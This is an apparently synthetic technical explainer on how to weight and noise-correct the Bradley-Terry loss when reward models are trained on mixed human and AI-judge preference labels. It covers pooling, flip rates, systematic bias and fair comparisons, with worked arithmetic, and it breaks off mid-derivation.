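# Weighting and noise-correcting losses when human and AI preference labels are trained on together

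## Human and AI preference labels and the loss they share

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Language model developers often collect hundreds of thousands of these labels and train reward models on them. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, where a higher score means a better response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot then learns to write responses that score highly.

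When the method was new, the labels came from people. Many now come from AI judges, which are language models prompted to pick the better of two responses, and some developers train on both kinds. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that NVIDIA built several of its Nemotron models on human preference data from Scale AI together with feedback from language models. He adds that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

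The standard training loss uses the same formula and weight for human and AI preference labels, even when a careful engineer and a prompted model give contradictory labels.

### One comparison, two labels

In an invented example, a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Response A is a one-line instruction to boil the egg for six minutes and then put it in cold water. Response B gives the same time within four paragraphs on egg size, altitude and food safety. The user votes for A.

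Now an AI judge gets the same prompt and two responses. Its instructions resemble those that Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. The judge must compare the responses from the user's perspective, consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and detail, and creativity where it applies, and then return A or B. Depth and detail are among the criteria, and the judge returns B.

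A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label, and the label's source is the person or model that produced it. If two sources prefer different responses from the same pair, they produce two comparisons that differ only in direction. Such disagreements are easy to miss in real data. In the mixed datasets that Driss and colleagues built, the human-labelled and Gemini-labelled rows do not overlap, so no pair of responses has both labels and nobody can see where the two sources would have disagreed.

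### The Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models learn from comparisons through a formula that statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking items by paired contests. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Lambert goes through the steps that lead from there to a training loss. Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, so that scores can take any value. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) turns the probability into

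P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it.

For a labelled comparison, the gap that counts is the reward difference D, the model's score for the response labelled as preferred minus its score for the other. The model's probability for the label in the dataset is then σ(D). Maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a statistical model, means choosing the parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible, and this amounts to minimising the average of

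loss = −log σ(D) = log(1 + e^(−D)).

Training works through the slope of this loss. Differentiating with respect to D gives −(1 − σ(D)), which is minus the probability that the model gave to the opposite label. The optimiser moves against the gradient, so each comparison pushes the score of the preferred response up and the score of the other response down, and the push is as large as the model's surprise. Three values show the range (own arithmetic from the two formulas, with natural logarithms):

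| Reward difference D | Probability of the label, σ(D) | Loss | Gradient with respect to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | −0.881 |

At D = 0, the model scores the two responses equally, and the loss gradient with respect to D has half its maximum magnitude of 1. At D = 2, the model already ranks the pair as labeled, so the gradient is small. At D = −2, the model ranks the pair the opposite way, and the gradient's magnitude is close to 1.

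In the egg example, suppose that the reward model, partway through training, scores the one-line answer at 1 and the long answer at −1. D is then 2 for the human label and −2 for the AI label, so the AI label pushes about 7.4 times as hard as the human one (0.881 against 0.119, own arithmetic). The loss gives the AI label more weight because that label contradicts the model's current scores. The stronger push harms the model if the user's vote reflects what people want, but corrects a mistake if the user clicked on the wrong button. The loss has no term for the label's source, so it weights the labels the same way in both cases.

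Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same loss but trains the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaces each reward score with a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under a fixed reference model. D is then the difference between two such terms.

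### Why developers mix the two sources

AI labels are used mostly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. At those prices, $10,000 buys at most about 10,000 human labels, or more than a million AI labels (own arithmetic).

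Human labelling is also slow. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) employed fewer than 20 trained annotators for roughly nine months to label comparisons for a family of open reward models. Each comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes, and the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Each pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70, well under Lambert's figure, though the annotators who were also authors worked unpaid. Labels from language models were often ten to a hundred times cheaper than that. At the Skywork team's pace, labelling the 155,577 comparisons that Driss and colleagues use would take between 52 and 78 weeks (own arithmetic), whereas an AI judge can label them in parallel.

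A developer who has some human labels can usually add many more AI labels. Driss and colleagues built one of their mixtures to match this situation, with 45,000 comparisons labelled by humans and 110,000 by Gemini. Whether the AI labels help depends on how good they are.

### How far the labels agree

Driss and colleagues also compared AI labels directly with human votes from Arena, a public website where users put a question to two AI models and vote for the better answer. They kept the single-turn conversations without ties and had Gemini 3 Flash label all 155,577 of them again. It picked the same winner as the original voter 68.12% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. The two disagreed on about 49,600 comparisons (own arithmetic).

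Driss and colleagues call this figure an accuracy, which is fair only if the voter is always right. Each original label is a single vote by an anonymous user, and how the errors divide between the two sides cannot be determined from an agreement rate alone.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* allows a closer look, because its comparison runs against labels of a higher grade. The team's "gold" labels are human judgments made under a strict protocol. Annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and had to get a language model to run code before judging it correct. They could also consult AI assistants, but the final decision was theirs. Liu and colleagues then had the gold comparisons labelled afresh in four ways and measured how often each way reproduced the gold label:

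| Who or what labelled the pair again | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

People beat AI judges by 6 points on objective pairs, such as fact-checking and code, and by 13 on subjective ones. A single reliability figure for an AI judge would hide that difference. Some caution is needed in treating the two lower rows as a ranking, because people working with AI tools also produced the gold labels, and a similar procedure should give similar answers. The gold set is also easier than raw data because annotators prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs they could not decide.

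People without AI tools missed the gold label on about one objective pair in five and one subjective pair in four, so the human labels in a training mixture are not necessarily clean.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) reports a similar result for a different task, labelling whether a source gives full, partial or no support to a sentence in an AI-written answer. The researchers sampled cases where a human judge and OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed, and an independent human judge labelled them from scratch. The new judge agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the cases and with the original human on 31%. These percentages do not carry over to reward modelling, because they cover only disputed cases and the labels are grades of support rather than preferences, but they are evidence against always settling disputes in the human's favour.

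Agreement also varies with the material and the raters. On 300 randomly chosen prompts, *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between human annotators. Agreement between humans and language models was around 80%, and in one case 90.33%, while agreement between different language models was always above 90%. These rates are higher than the 68.12% on Arena, so it is risky to borrow an agreement rate from another dataset.

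### Random error, systematic bias and taste

When a person and an AI judge disagree, at least three different things can have happened, and they call for different remedies.

One kind of label error is random. An annotator late in a shift skims two nearly identical answers and clicks on the wrong one. Liu and colleagues found many pairs where this could easily happen, for instance where the user's question was vague and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words. Random errors don't consistently favour one kind of answer, so more data makes the true preference clearer. Suppose that people would prefer the shorter answer in 1,000 comparisons and that a source gets 20% of them wrong at random. Then 800 labels favour the shorter answer and 200 the longer one. With ten times the data, the split is 8,000 to 2,000, which gives the reward model stronger evidence for the correct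 preference (own arithmetic, assuming independent errors).

Systematic bias is error in a fixed direction. If a judge that always picks the longer response labels the same 1,000 comparisons, all 1,000 labels are wrong. Ten times the data gives 10,000 wrong labels, and the reward model learns to treat length as quality. AI judges are prone to biases like this. Lambert notes that several studies have found that they prefer their own responses to those of other models. A second AI judge may be a poor check on the first, because the language models in *TaP* agreed with one another more often than people did.

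Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels are the reverse. This is a useful starting point, not a measurement, and his own chapter on preference data qualifies it. The chapter describes human biases towards responses that open well, flattery, agreement with the user, length and certain formatting. Some votes recorded as human also don't come from humans. Arena supplied Driss and colleagues with 10,000 examples that it had flagged as bot or adversarial activity.

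Labels can also differ because of taste, in which case neither is wrong. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to compare pairs of responses both overall and on single qualities such as clarity or specificity. For one pair, about a home workout, 19 AI judges split 8 to 11 over which response was better. All 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found A more insightful. The judges agreed on these qualities but weighted them differently. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on 21 cases chosen because models disagreed about them. The raters agreed with one another 92.8% of the time on the single qualities but only 57.6% of the time on the overall winner. The set is too small and selective to show how common such cases are, but it does show that they occur among people.

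A loss that treats all disagreement as error will correct for some of these people's real preferences as if they were mistakes. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that disagreement between annotators is not always noise and that majority voting can erase real differences between them. The Bradley-Terry model can represent a divided opinion, but not who holds which view. If 60 people in 100 would choose A, a score gap of about 0.41 in A's favour expresses that split (own arithmetic, since σ(0.41) ≈ 0.60). In early experiments that they describe as under-studied, Liu and colleagues mixed pairs with opposite preferences and found that the reward models tended to rely on spurious cues such as text format.

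Whether a labeler's preference counts as bias or taste depends on the standard the developer has in mind. Cao and colleagues found that longer responses tend to win in one public dataset, Nectar, and lose in another, PPE Best-of-K. A judge that favors long answers would look sound when measured against Nectar and biased when measured against PPE Best-of-K. Someone therefore has to decide whose preferences the reward model should learn before a source's error rate can be defined.

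### Four ways to treat the sources differently

Once that decision is made, a developer can build the difference between sources into the loss in four ways. Source weights multiply the loss of every human-labelled comparison by one number and the loss of every AI-labelled comparison by another. A loss that allows for error rates uses each source's flip rate, the probability that the source gives the opposite of the correct label, to adjust the penalty for going against its labels. With learned weights, the developer looks for the weights that produce the best model on a target set, a small collection of trusted human-labelled comparisons kept out of ordinary training. A debiased loss uses AI labels and adds a correction, which the developer estimates from comparisons labelled by both people and the AI judge.

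## Simple pooling: what it learns and how to compare another method with it

Pooling combines all human and AI comparisons into one dataset and trains on it with a single Bradley-Terry loss. It is the simplest way to use both kinds of label, and a method that treats the sources differently has to beat it to justify the added complexity.

### Pooling weights each source by its count

Suppose a dataset holds N comparisons, of which n_k have labels from source k. The pooled loss is the average over all of them:

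L_pool = (1/N) Σ −log σ(D), summed over all N comparisons.

Now sort the comparisons by source and write L_k for the average loss on those from source k. The same sum becomes

L_pool = Σ_k (n_k / N) L_k.

Simple pooling weights each source's average loss by that source's share of the dataset. Driss and colleagues built a mixture of 45,000 human and 110,000 Gemini labels, so human labels supply 29% of the loss terms and Gemini labels 71% (own arithmetic). A developer who pools therefore chooses source weights, usually without meaning to, because the number of labels from each source depends mostly on what they cost.

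*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of RLHFlow, a public pool that many reward models train on. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, accounts for 340,025 of the pool's 796,391 comparisons, or 43%. The four datasets based on human judgments together account for 34% (own arithmetic). The human share can be much smaller. In the preference data that the *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes for a model that handles images and text, 30,000 of roughly 580,000 comparisons are based on human scores. If every comparison counts the same, those 30,000 account for about 5% of the loss.

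This weighting can be easy to miss when a data mix is described by its budget. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) priced a human preference example at $1.30 and a synthetic one, which language models wrote and labelled, at about one cent. At those prices, spending 95% of a $13,000 budget on human examples buys 9,500 of them, and the remaining 5% buys about 64,000 synthetic ones. The human examples then make up 13% of the loss. Even with 99% of the budget, their share is only 44% (own arithmetic).

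### What a flexible model learns from the pool

Take a large number of comparisons of one kind, such as a short answer A against a long answer B to a simple question. Source k prefers A with probability p_k, and supplies a share s_k of the labels on comparisons of this kind. A label drawn at random then favours A with probability

p̄ = Σ_k s_k p_k.

Let d be the model's score for A minus its score for B. A label for A gives a reward difference D = d, and a label for B gives D = −d, so the expected loss is

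−p̄ log σ(d) − (1 − p̄) log σ(−d).

Its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p̄. The derivative is negative while the model's probability for A is below p̄ and positive above it, so the loss is lowest where

σ(d) = p̄.

The model learns p̄, the count-weighted average of the sources' preference probabilities (own derivation). Inverting the logistic function, as Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) do in *Generative Reward Models*, converts p̄ into a score gap, d = log(p̄ / (1 − p̄)).

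This result assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit a separate gap for each kind of comparison. Real training differs from these assumptions in a few ways.

Most comparisons have only one label, so a model that memorised every label would push each score gap towards infinity in that label's direction instead of learning an average. The model averages labels because similar comparisons share its parameters and because training stops early. Liu and colleagues, for example, made one pass over the data in their early experiments.

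The share s_k also depends on the kind of comparison, and for some kinds it may be very different from the share in the whole dataset. Driss and colleagues drew their human and Gemini rows at random from the same pool, so the split should be near 29 to 71 for every topic. In the RLHFlow pool, one expert-labelled dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, covers safety. It makes up 3% of the comparisons but probably has far more than 3% of the influence on which answers the model treats as safe.

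A reward model gives each response one score, and averaged probabilities don't always fit a single set of scores. Suppose people's preferences match score gaps of 2 between A and B and 2 between B and C, hence 4 between A and C, while an AI judge picks at random. If people and the AI judge each supply half the labels, the averaged probabilities imply gaps of 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05. The first two gaps should add up to the third, but they total 1.60, so the model can only fit all three approximately (own arithmetic).

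### Random flips shrink the gaps but keep the order

Let P be the probability that an error-free label would favour A, and let the source report the opposite with probability e, whatever the comparison. A label for A can come about in two ways: it should have been A and the source got it right, or it should have been B and the source flipped it. The observed probability is

(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P.

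Subtracting one half from both sides shows what the flips do:

observed probability − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½).

The flips multiply every preference's distance from an even split by the same factor, 1 − 2e. While e is below one half, the factor is positive, so the better response is still preferred more often. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove the same formula for DPO in *ROPO* and conclude that DPO does not tolerate noise, because the learned probabilities move further from the true ones as e grows.

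Score gaps shrink unevenly. With a flip rate of 20% (own arithmetic):

| True probability P | Observed probability | True score gap | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.560 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.740 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

No gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however strong the preference, so an excellent answer and a good one score above a bad answer by similar amounts. In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the chatbot drifts from its starting point, so if the gaps shrink and the penalty stays the same, the chatbot changes less. A smaller penalty can compensate in part, but no single setting suits all three rows of the table.

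Pooling two sources with different flip rates gives the same result as one source with the average flip rate. If people flip 10% of their labels and the judge flips 25%, the mixture of 45,000 human labels and 110,000 judge labels has a flip rate of 20.6% (own arithmetic). With unlimited data, the pooled model would still put every pair in the right order.

Flips increase the number of labels needed to find out which of two responses people prefer. When opinion is nearly even, that number grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate (own derivation, for a simple majority vote). Compared with no flips, a rate of 20% requires 2.8 times as many labels and a rate of 40% requires 25 times as many. Liang and colleagues cite studies that found noise levels of 20% to 40% in preference data, and one in which 10% more noise could cut DPO's win rate by 30%. The formula predicts that flips at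 these rates won't change the order of the responses, so the damage presumably comes from limited data and from memorising wrong labels.

When the error rate is above one half, the order reverses, and flipping the labels makes them useful. Liu and colleagues tried this with comparisons that had failed their quality checks. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses and added the flipped comparisons to the training data of their best 8-billion-parameter reward model. Its average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that most of the original labels were wrong.

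### Systematic bias can reverse a ranking

Suppose people prefer the short answer A to the long answer B by 60 to 40, and an AI judge that likes detail prefers B by 70 to 30. If h is the human share of the labels, the pooled model learns

p̄ = 0.6h + 0.3(1 − h) = 0.3 + 0.3h.

This exceeds one half only when h is above two thirds, so once AI labels make up more than a third of the mixture, the reward model ranks B first, against the majority of people. With 45,000 human labels, that happens after 22,500 AI labels. With 110,000 AI labels, p̄ is 0.39 and B's score is higher by 0.46 (own arithmetic).

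Random flips of labels that split 60 to 40 could not have produced this judge's 30 to 70 split, because reversing every label would give only 40 to 60, so the judge must be applying a different standard.

In general, if people favour A with probability p_H > ½ and the judge with probability p_J < ½, the ranking flips at a human share of

h* = (½ − p_J) / (p_H − p_J).

| People who prefer A | Judge's probability for A | Human share needed to keep A ahead |
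|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | over 33% |
| 60% | 30% | over 67% |
| 75% | 30% | over 44% |
| 90% | 30% | over 33% |

A mixture with 29% human labels gets all four cases wrong. If the AI judge prefers A 30% of the time, people would have to prefer A nearly 99% of the time for the pooled labels to favor A (own arithmetic).

AI labels can still help on comparisons where the judge prefers the same response as people, even if less strongly. Suppose a reward model has only 25 human labels on some kind of comparison, where people prefer A by 60 to 40. B will come out ahead by chance about 15% of the time. Adding 60 labels from a judge that prefers A by 55 to 45 lowers this to about 11%, while adding 60 from the judge that prefers B by 70 to 30 raises it to about 99% (own arithmetic, normal approximation). A real dataset contains both situations, so algebra alone can't show whether pooling beats training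 on the human labels alone.

### What happened when researchers pooled the labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) mostly compares models trained on human labels with models trained on AI labels, but an appendix reports one experiment that used both. The task was to summarise Reddit posts. For the AI labels, Google's PaLM 2 Large gave the probability that each summary was the better one, instead of just choosing between them. The team trained a new reward model on the human-labelled and AI-labelled datasets together, then used it to train a summariser by reinforcement learning.

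Human raters preferred summaries from the summariser trained on both human and AI labels to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time. The summariser trained on human labels alone beat the baseline 74% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the two were compared directly, the combined summariser won 48% of the time. After correcting for summary length, the gap was slightly wider, with win rates over the baseline of 61% for the combined summariser and 67% for the one trained on human labels alone.

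Combining the labels brought no gain here, but one experiment on one task can't rule out a benefit elsewhere. The human dataset was already large, with 92,000 comparisons. A reward model trained only on AI labels was also less accurate at predicting held-out human preferences for summaries, at 74.2% compared with 79.3% for one trained on human labels. The appendix doesn't give the number of AI labels, so their share of the combined data is unknown. Lee and colleagues suggest that using far more AI labels, or training on AI labels first and refining with human ones, might work better.

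The 2026 experiment by Banerjee and colleagues covers more models and two tasks, helpful dialogue and summarisation. They fixed the budget at $13,000 and spent 95% to 99% of it on human data in the mixtures. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first on the preferred responses and then with DPO. The mixtures rarely beat the better of the two pure sources. On summarisation, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B beat the reference summaries 52% to 56% of the time when trained on the mixtures, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B on helpfulness was the one partial exception. The better of its two runs slightly exceeded the pure human result at two of the splits, but the average of the runs did not.

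The evidence isn't strong enough to support Banerjee and colleagues' advice that developers commit to one source, which rests on their suggestion that a mixture dilutes whichever source would have done better alone. The synthetic examples had different prompts and responses as well as different labels, so we can't separate an effect of the AI judge from an effect of the text. An AI judge also decided the contests. The comparison favors synthetic data too, because its 72% is the best result from several budgets, while the mixture ran at only one.

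In the paper, training on SHP, a dataset that infers human preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, left all three models below their untrained baselines on helpfulness. SHP makes up 12% of the RLHFlow pool (own arithmetic), and equal weighting gives each of its labels as much influence as a label from a careful annotator.

Driss and colleagues found that pooling their human and Gemini labels improved on Gemini labels alone but not on the 45,000 human labels alone.

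Pooling has worked well after heavy cleaning. Liu and colleagues used the plain Bradley-Terry loss to train reward models on 26 million comparisons curated by humans and AI, and the best model led all open reward models on seven benchmarks. The cleaning seems to have been essential. In a trial with an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did not improve on the starting model. Filtering a sample with AI judges alone added 0.1 points, which they say could be chance, while human filtering put the model 2.3 points above its starting score.

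### Choosing who labels each comparison

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) leave the loss unchanged and instead choose which comparisons people should label. They built MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons that each have both human and GPT-4 labels, so they could assemble many versions that differ only in whose label each comparison uses.

Miranda (2024) explains the procedure in an Allen Institute for AI blog post, also titled *Hybrid preferences*. The researchers trained reward models on mixtures of human and AI labels and recorded each model's score on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. They described each mixture by counting the human-labeled comparisons that had a given feature, such as a long prompt or two similar responses. They then fitted a quadratic regression to predict the RewardBench score from those counts, so they could simulate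 many new mixtures without training on them and choose the one with the highest predicted score.

The chosen mixtures beat both all-human and all-AI labels by 7% to 13% on RewardBench. For MultiPref, human labels on about 37% of comparisons did better than human labels on all of them. The comparisons that gained most from a human label had prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that simple cases may not need a person, while the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for the model.

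Routing changes the labels but leaves every comparison with the same weight in the loss. It makes the human share in the formula for p̄ depend on the kind of comparison. The share can be close to one where the judge is unreliable, so the pooled model learns mostly human preferences for those comparisons. Ordinary pooling would apply the same 37% human share to every kind of comparison.

The RewardBench figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because the predictor learned to maximise scores on that benchmark. Liu and colleagues found that raising a reward model's RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 does not reliably improve its results on other tests. The method still gave a gain of 2% to 3% when Miranda and colleagues used their reward models to choose the best of several responses on other benchmarks, and it also worked on preference datasets that the predictor had not seen.

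### What a fair comparison with pooling needs

When a developer tests whether a new weighting scheme beats pooling, several things other than the weights can change the result.

Both versions need the same number of optimiser steps (updates to the model's parameters). If the datasets differ in size, equal passes over the data give different numbers of steps. Banerjee and colleagues trained for two passes with 16 examples per step, so 10,000 human examples gave 1,250 steps of DPO, and a helpfulness mixture with 95% of the budget spent on human data gave about 9,150 (own arithmetic). Extra steps can help or hurt. On their largest synthetic dataset, one model's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%.

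The weights should average 1 over the dataset. If a developer triples the weight of the 45,000 human comparisons and leaves the 110,000 AI ones at 1, the average rises to 1.58. Under plain gradient descent, that has the same effect as keeping the new proportions and raising the learning rate by 58%, so an improvement could come from the higher learning rate instead of the weighting. Dividing both weights by 1.58 fixes this, giving 1.90 for human comparisons and 0.63 for AI ones (own arithmetic). Optimisers such as Adam rescale each update by the size of recent gradients, which cancels much of a constant factor, but the factor can still matter if gradient size is capped. The developer should also put equal effort into tuning the learning rate for both methods.

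Training is partly random because the order of the data and some initial parameters depend on a random seed. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on three similar samples of data and found differences of up to 0.6 points, so a half-point gain from a single run is weak evidence that a method is better. Driss and colleagues used matched seeds for the weighted and unweighted versions, which removes some of this randomness from the comparison. Banerjee and colleagues used two seeds per setting, which is enough to notice an unstable result but too few to measure the variation between runs well.

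Some weighting methods need extra human labels to choose the weights. The pooled version must get those labels too, as ordinary training data, or the weighting method may do better only because it used more human labels. Driss and colleagues took a fixed budget of trusted comparisons on science, mathematics and coding, and compared putting all of them into training, using all of them to choose weights, and splitting them between the two. They also gave every method the same 100 comparisons, separate from the test set, for deciding when to stop training.

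It also helps to compare the method with training on the human labels alone. Pooling did no better than this in either Lee's or Driss's experiments, so a method could beat pooling and still gain nothing from the AI labels.

The test labels should come from people whose preferences the developer wants the model to learn. If an AI judge supplied them, a model would score higher for copying AI preferences, including the biases that the weights were meant to reduce. Human test labels also contain errors. If they flip at random with probability t, independently of the model's mistakes, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of t + (1 − 2t)a. At t = 20%, a real gain of 2 points is measured as 1.2 points (own derivation).

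A reported gain also needs its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary across test sets of the same size. The standard error of an accuracy a on n independent comparisons is √(a(1 − a)/n). Driss and colleagues have 547 test comparisons for expert prompts and 6,796 for science, mathematics and coding. At 75% accuracy, the standard errors would be 1.9 and 0.5 percentage points (my calculation).

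Testing two methods on the same comparisons gives a more precise estimate of the difference in their accuracy, because on most comparisons both are right or both are wrong. For example, if only the weighted model is right on 110 of 2,000 test comparisons and only the pooled model is right on 70, the weighted model leads by 2 points. If both models are about 75% accurate, treating their accuracies as independent gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Using only the comparisons where the models differ gives a standard error of 0.67 points, which makes the lead three standard errors (own arithmetic). This doesn't cover the variation between training runs, which the developer has to measure by training with several seeds.

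A reward model with higher accuracy on human preferences doesn't necessarily lead to a better chatbot. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models for summarisation on AI labels from different prompts. One had 77.9% accuracy on human preferences and the other had 74.2%, but human raters preferred summaries from the summariser trained with the less accurate model 59% of the time. A developer who cares about the final chatbot should train one with each reward model and have people compare the answers.

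## Fixed weights that give human comparisons more influence

With pooling, a source's influence depends on how many labels it supplied. A developer can change that by choosing a weight w_k for each source k and multiplying the loss of all its comparisons by that number:

L_w = (1/N) Σ_k w_k Σ −log σ(D) = Σ_k (w_k n_k / N) L_k,

where the inner sum runs over the n_k comparisons from source k. If the weights average 1 over the dataset, source k's share of the loss is s_k = w_k n_k / N. The earlier result for pooling still holds with these shares, so a flexible model learns p̄ = Σ_k s_k p_k.

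For a given mixture, the human and AI shares of the loss depend only on r, the ratio of the human weight to the AI weight. In the mixture of 45,000 human and 110,000 Gemini labels that Driss and colleagues built, human labels make up 29% of the loss at r = 1 and half at r = 2.4. In the earlier example of the judge biased toward long answers, the short answer still ranks higher only if the human share is above two thirds, which requires r above 4.9 in this mixture (own arithmetic).

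### Three ways to apply the weight

A developer can give human comparisons more influence by multiplying the loss by a fixed weight, as in the formula, by sampling human comparisons more often without changing the loss, or by training on the AI labels first and the human labels last.

Multiplying a comparison's loss by a weight and drawing the comparison more often in proportion to that weight produce the same gradient on average, but multiplying makes the gradient noisier. Suppose every comparison's gradient has about the same squared length, G². If training draws comparisons uniformly and multiplies each gradient by its weight w, the average squared length is G² times the average of w². If training draws comparisons in proportion to w instead, the average squared length stays at G². For weights that average 1, the average of w² is at least 1. In the mixture above, it is 1.3 for r = 2.8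 and 2.3 for r = 10 (own derivation).

The noise is worse when human labels are rare. The Kwai Keye-VL preference data contain about 30,000 human-scored comparisons out of 580,000. With 16 comparisons per step, about 43% of steps would have no human label at all (own arithmetic), and a large weight would pull the other steps sharply towards their few human labels. Many training setups also cap the size of the gradient, which shrinks the most heavily weighted steps most, so human labels have less influence than the developer intended.

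Drawing human comparisons more often avoids this noise but repeats examples. If r = 10 and the number of draws stays at 155,000, each human comparison is drawn 2.8 times on average and each AI comparison 0.28 times, so training never uses most of the AI labels (own arithmetic). Repetition gives the model more chances to memorise individual labels, including wrong ones.

Training on AI labels first and human labels last, which Lee and colleagues suggested trying, involves no explicit weight. Its effect depends on how long the human stage lasts and how large its steps are. A simplified model shows how. Near its minimum, a loss is roughly quadratic along each direction in parameter space, with some curvature c. Suppose the AI stage ends at θ_A and human labels alone would lead to θ_H. After m steps on human labels at learning rate η, the parameter is

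θ = θ_H + (1 − ηc)^m (θ_A − θ_H).

The factor (1 − ηc)^m is the share of the AI labels' influence that remains after m steps of training on human labels. After 100 steps it is 0.6% for ηc = 0.05, 37% for ηc = 0.01 and 90% for ηc = 0.001 (own derivation). Curvature is higher for parameters that more human comparisons bear on, so the human stage overrides the AI labels on common kinds of comparison and leaves them mostly in place on rare ones. This is useful if the AI judge is sound on rare topics and harmful if it is biased on them.

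Driss and colleagues prove a related result for a linear model. Half of the first-stage labels contain a small error of size δ correlated with an irrelevant feature. Training then continues on n′ correct labels, fewer than the model has parameters. The final squared error stays above a fixed multiple of δ², however many first-stage labels there are. The second stage leaves at least a fraction (λ / (λ + n′))² of the error, where λ is the total variance of the model's many weak features. If λ equals n′, at least a quarter remains. Training only on well-chosen first-stage examples removes the error completely, but a fixed source weight can't make that selection because it applies equally to every AI label.

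Most learning-rate schedules lower the rate towards zero by the end of a run, so human labels placed last in a single run get the smallest steps. Training on the human labels in a separate stage with its own schedule avoids this.

### The best weight for random flips

For a nearly tied pair, an error-free label would favour A with probability ½ + g, where g is small. As shown for pooling, random flips at rate e_k shrink this lead from g to (1 − 2e_k)g.

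When the model scores the two responses equally, a label for A pushes the score gap up by ½ and a label for B pushes it down by ½. The average push is (1 − 2e_k)g, and its variance is almost exactly ¼ for every source. A noisier source therefore has the same variance and a weaker signal. Adding up the weighted pushes from all comparisons of this kind gives a squared signal, relative to the variance, of

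4g² [Σ_k n_k w_k (1 − 2e_k)]² / Σ_k n_k w_k².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when w_k is proportional to 1 − 2e_k (own derivation).

If Arena's voters were always right, Gemini's 68% agreement with them would mean a flip rate of 0.32. A Gemini label would have 0.36 times the signal of a human one, so a human comparison should get about 2.8 times the weight (1/0.36). Human errors lower this ratio. If people flip 10% of labels and the judge flips 25%, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The developer therefore needs to estimate each source's flip rate.

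Dividing the expression by 4g² gives the number of error-free labels that would be equally informative. The table applies this to 45,000 error-free human labels and 110,000 AI labels with a flip rate of 0.32 (own arithmetic):

| Human weight relative to AI weight | Equivalent error-free labels |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 45,000 |
| 1 (pooling) | 46,200 |
| 2 | 57,900 |
| 2.8 | 59,300 |
| 5 | 56,700 |
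| 10 | 52,000 |

Pooling gains almost nothing from the AI labels, which may partly explain why it didn't beat human labels alone in Driss and colleagues' experiment. With the best weight, the AI labels are equivalent to 14,300 extra human labels. Any ratio from 2 to 5 comes within 5% of the best result, so a rough estimate of the flip rate is enough.

With equal weights, adding noisy labels can make the result worse. Adding only 45,000 AI labels to the 45,000 human ones lowers the equivalent number of human labels to 41,600. At this flip rate, pooling does worse than human labels alone until there are about 2.2 AI labels for every human one (own arithmetic). With the best weights, extra labels never reduce that number.

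The derivation covers only near-ties. If error-free labels would favour A by 90 to 10, human labels are much more consistent than the judge's, and the best ratio of human to judge weight rises to about 7 (own derivation). Such pairs need few labels, so a weight chosen for near-ties does them little harm.

Weighting also leaves the score gaps too small. At r = 2.8, the average flip rate in the loss falls from 23% to 15%, but a 15% flip rate still shrinks every preference's distance from an even split by 30% (own arithmetic). Correcting the gaps requires a loss that accounts for each source's flip rate.

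### The best weight for systematic bias

Now suppose the developer wants to estimate a single quantity, such as how strongly people prefer A to B. The human labels give an unbiased estimate with variance v/n_H, where v is the variance of one label. The AI labels give an estimate with variance v/n_A that is wrong by b on average. If the AI estimate gets a share a and the human estimate gets 1 − a, and their random errors are independent, the expected squared error is

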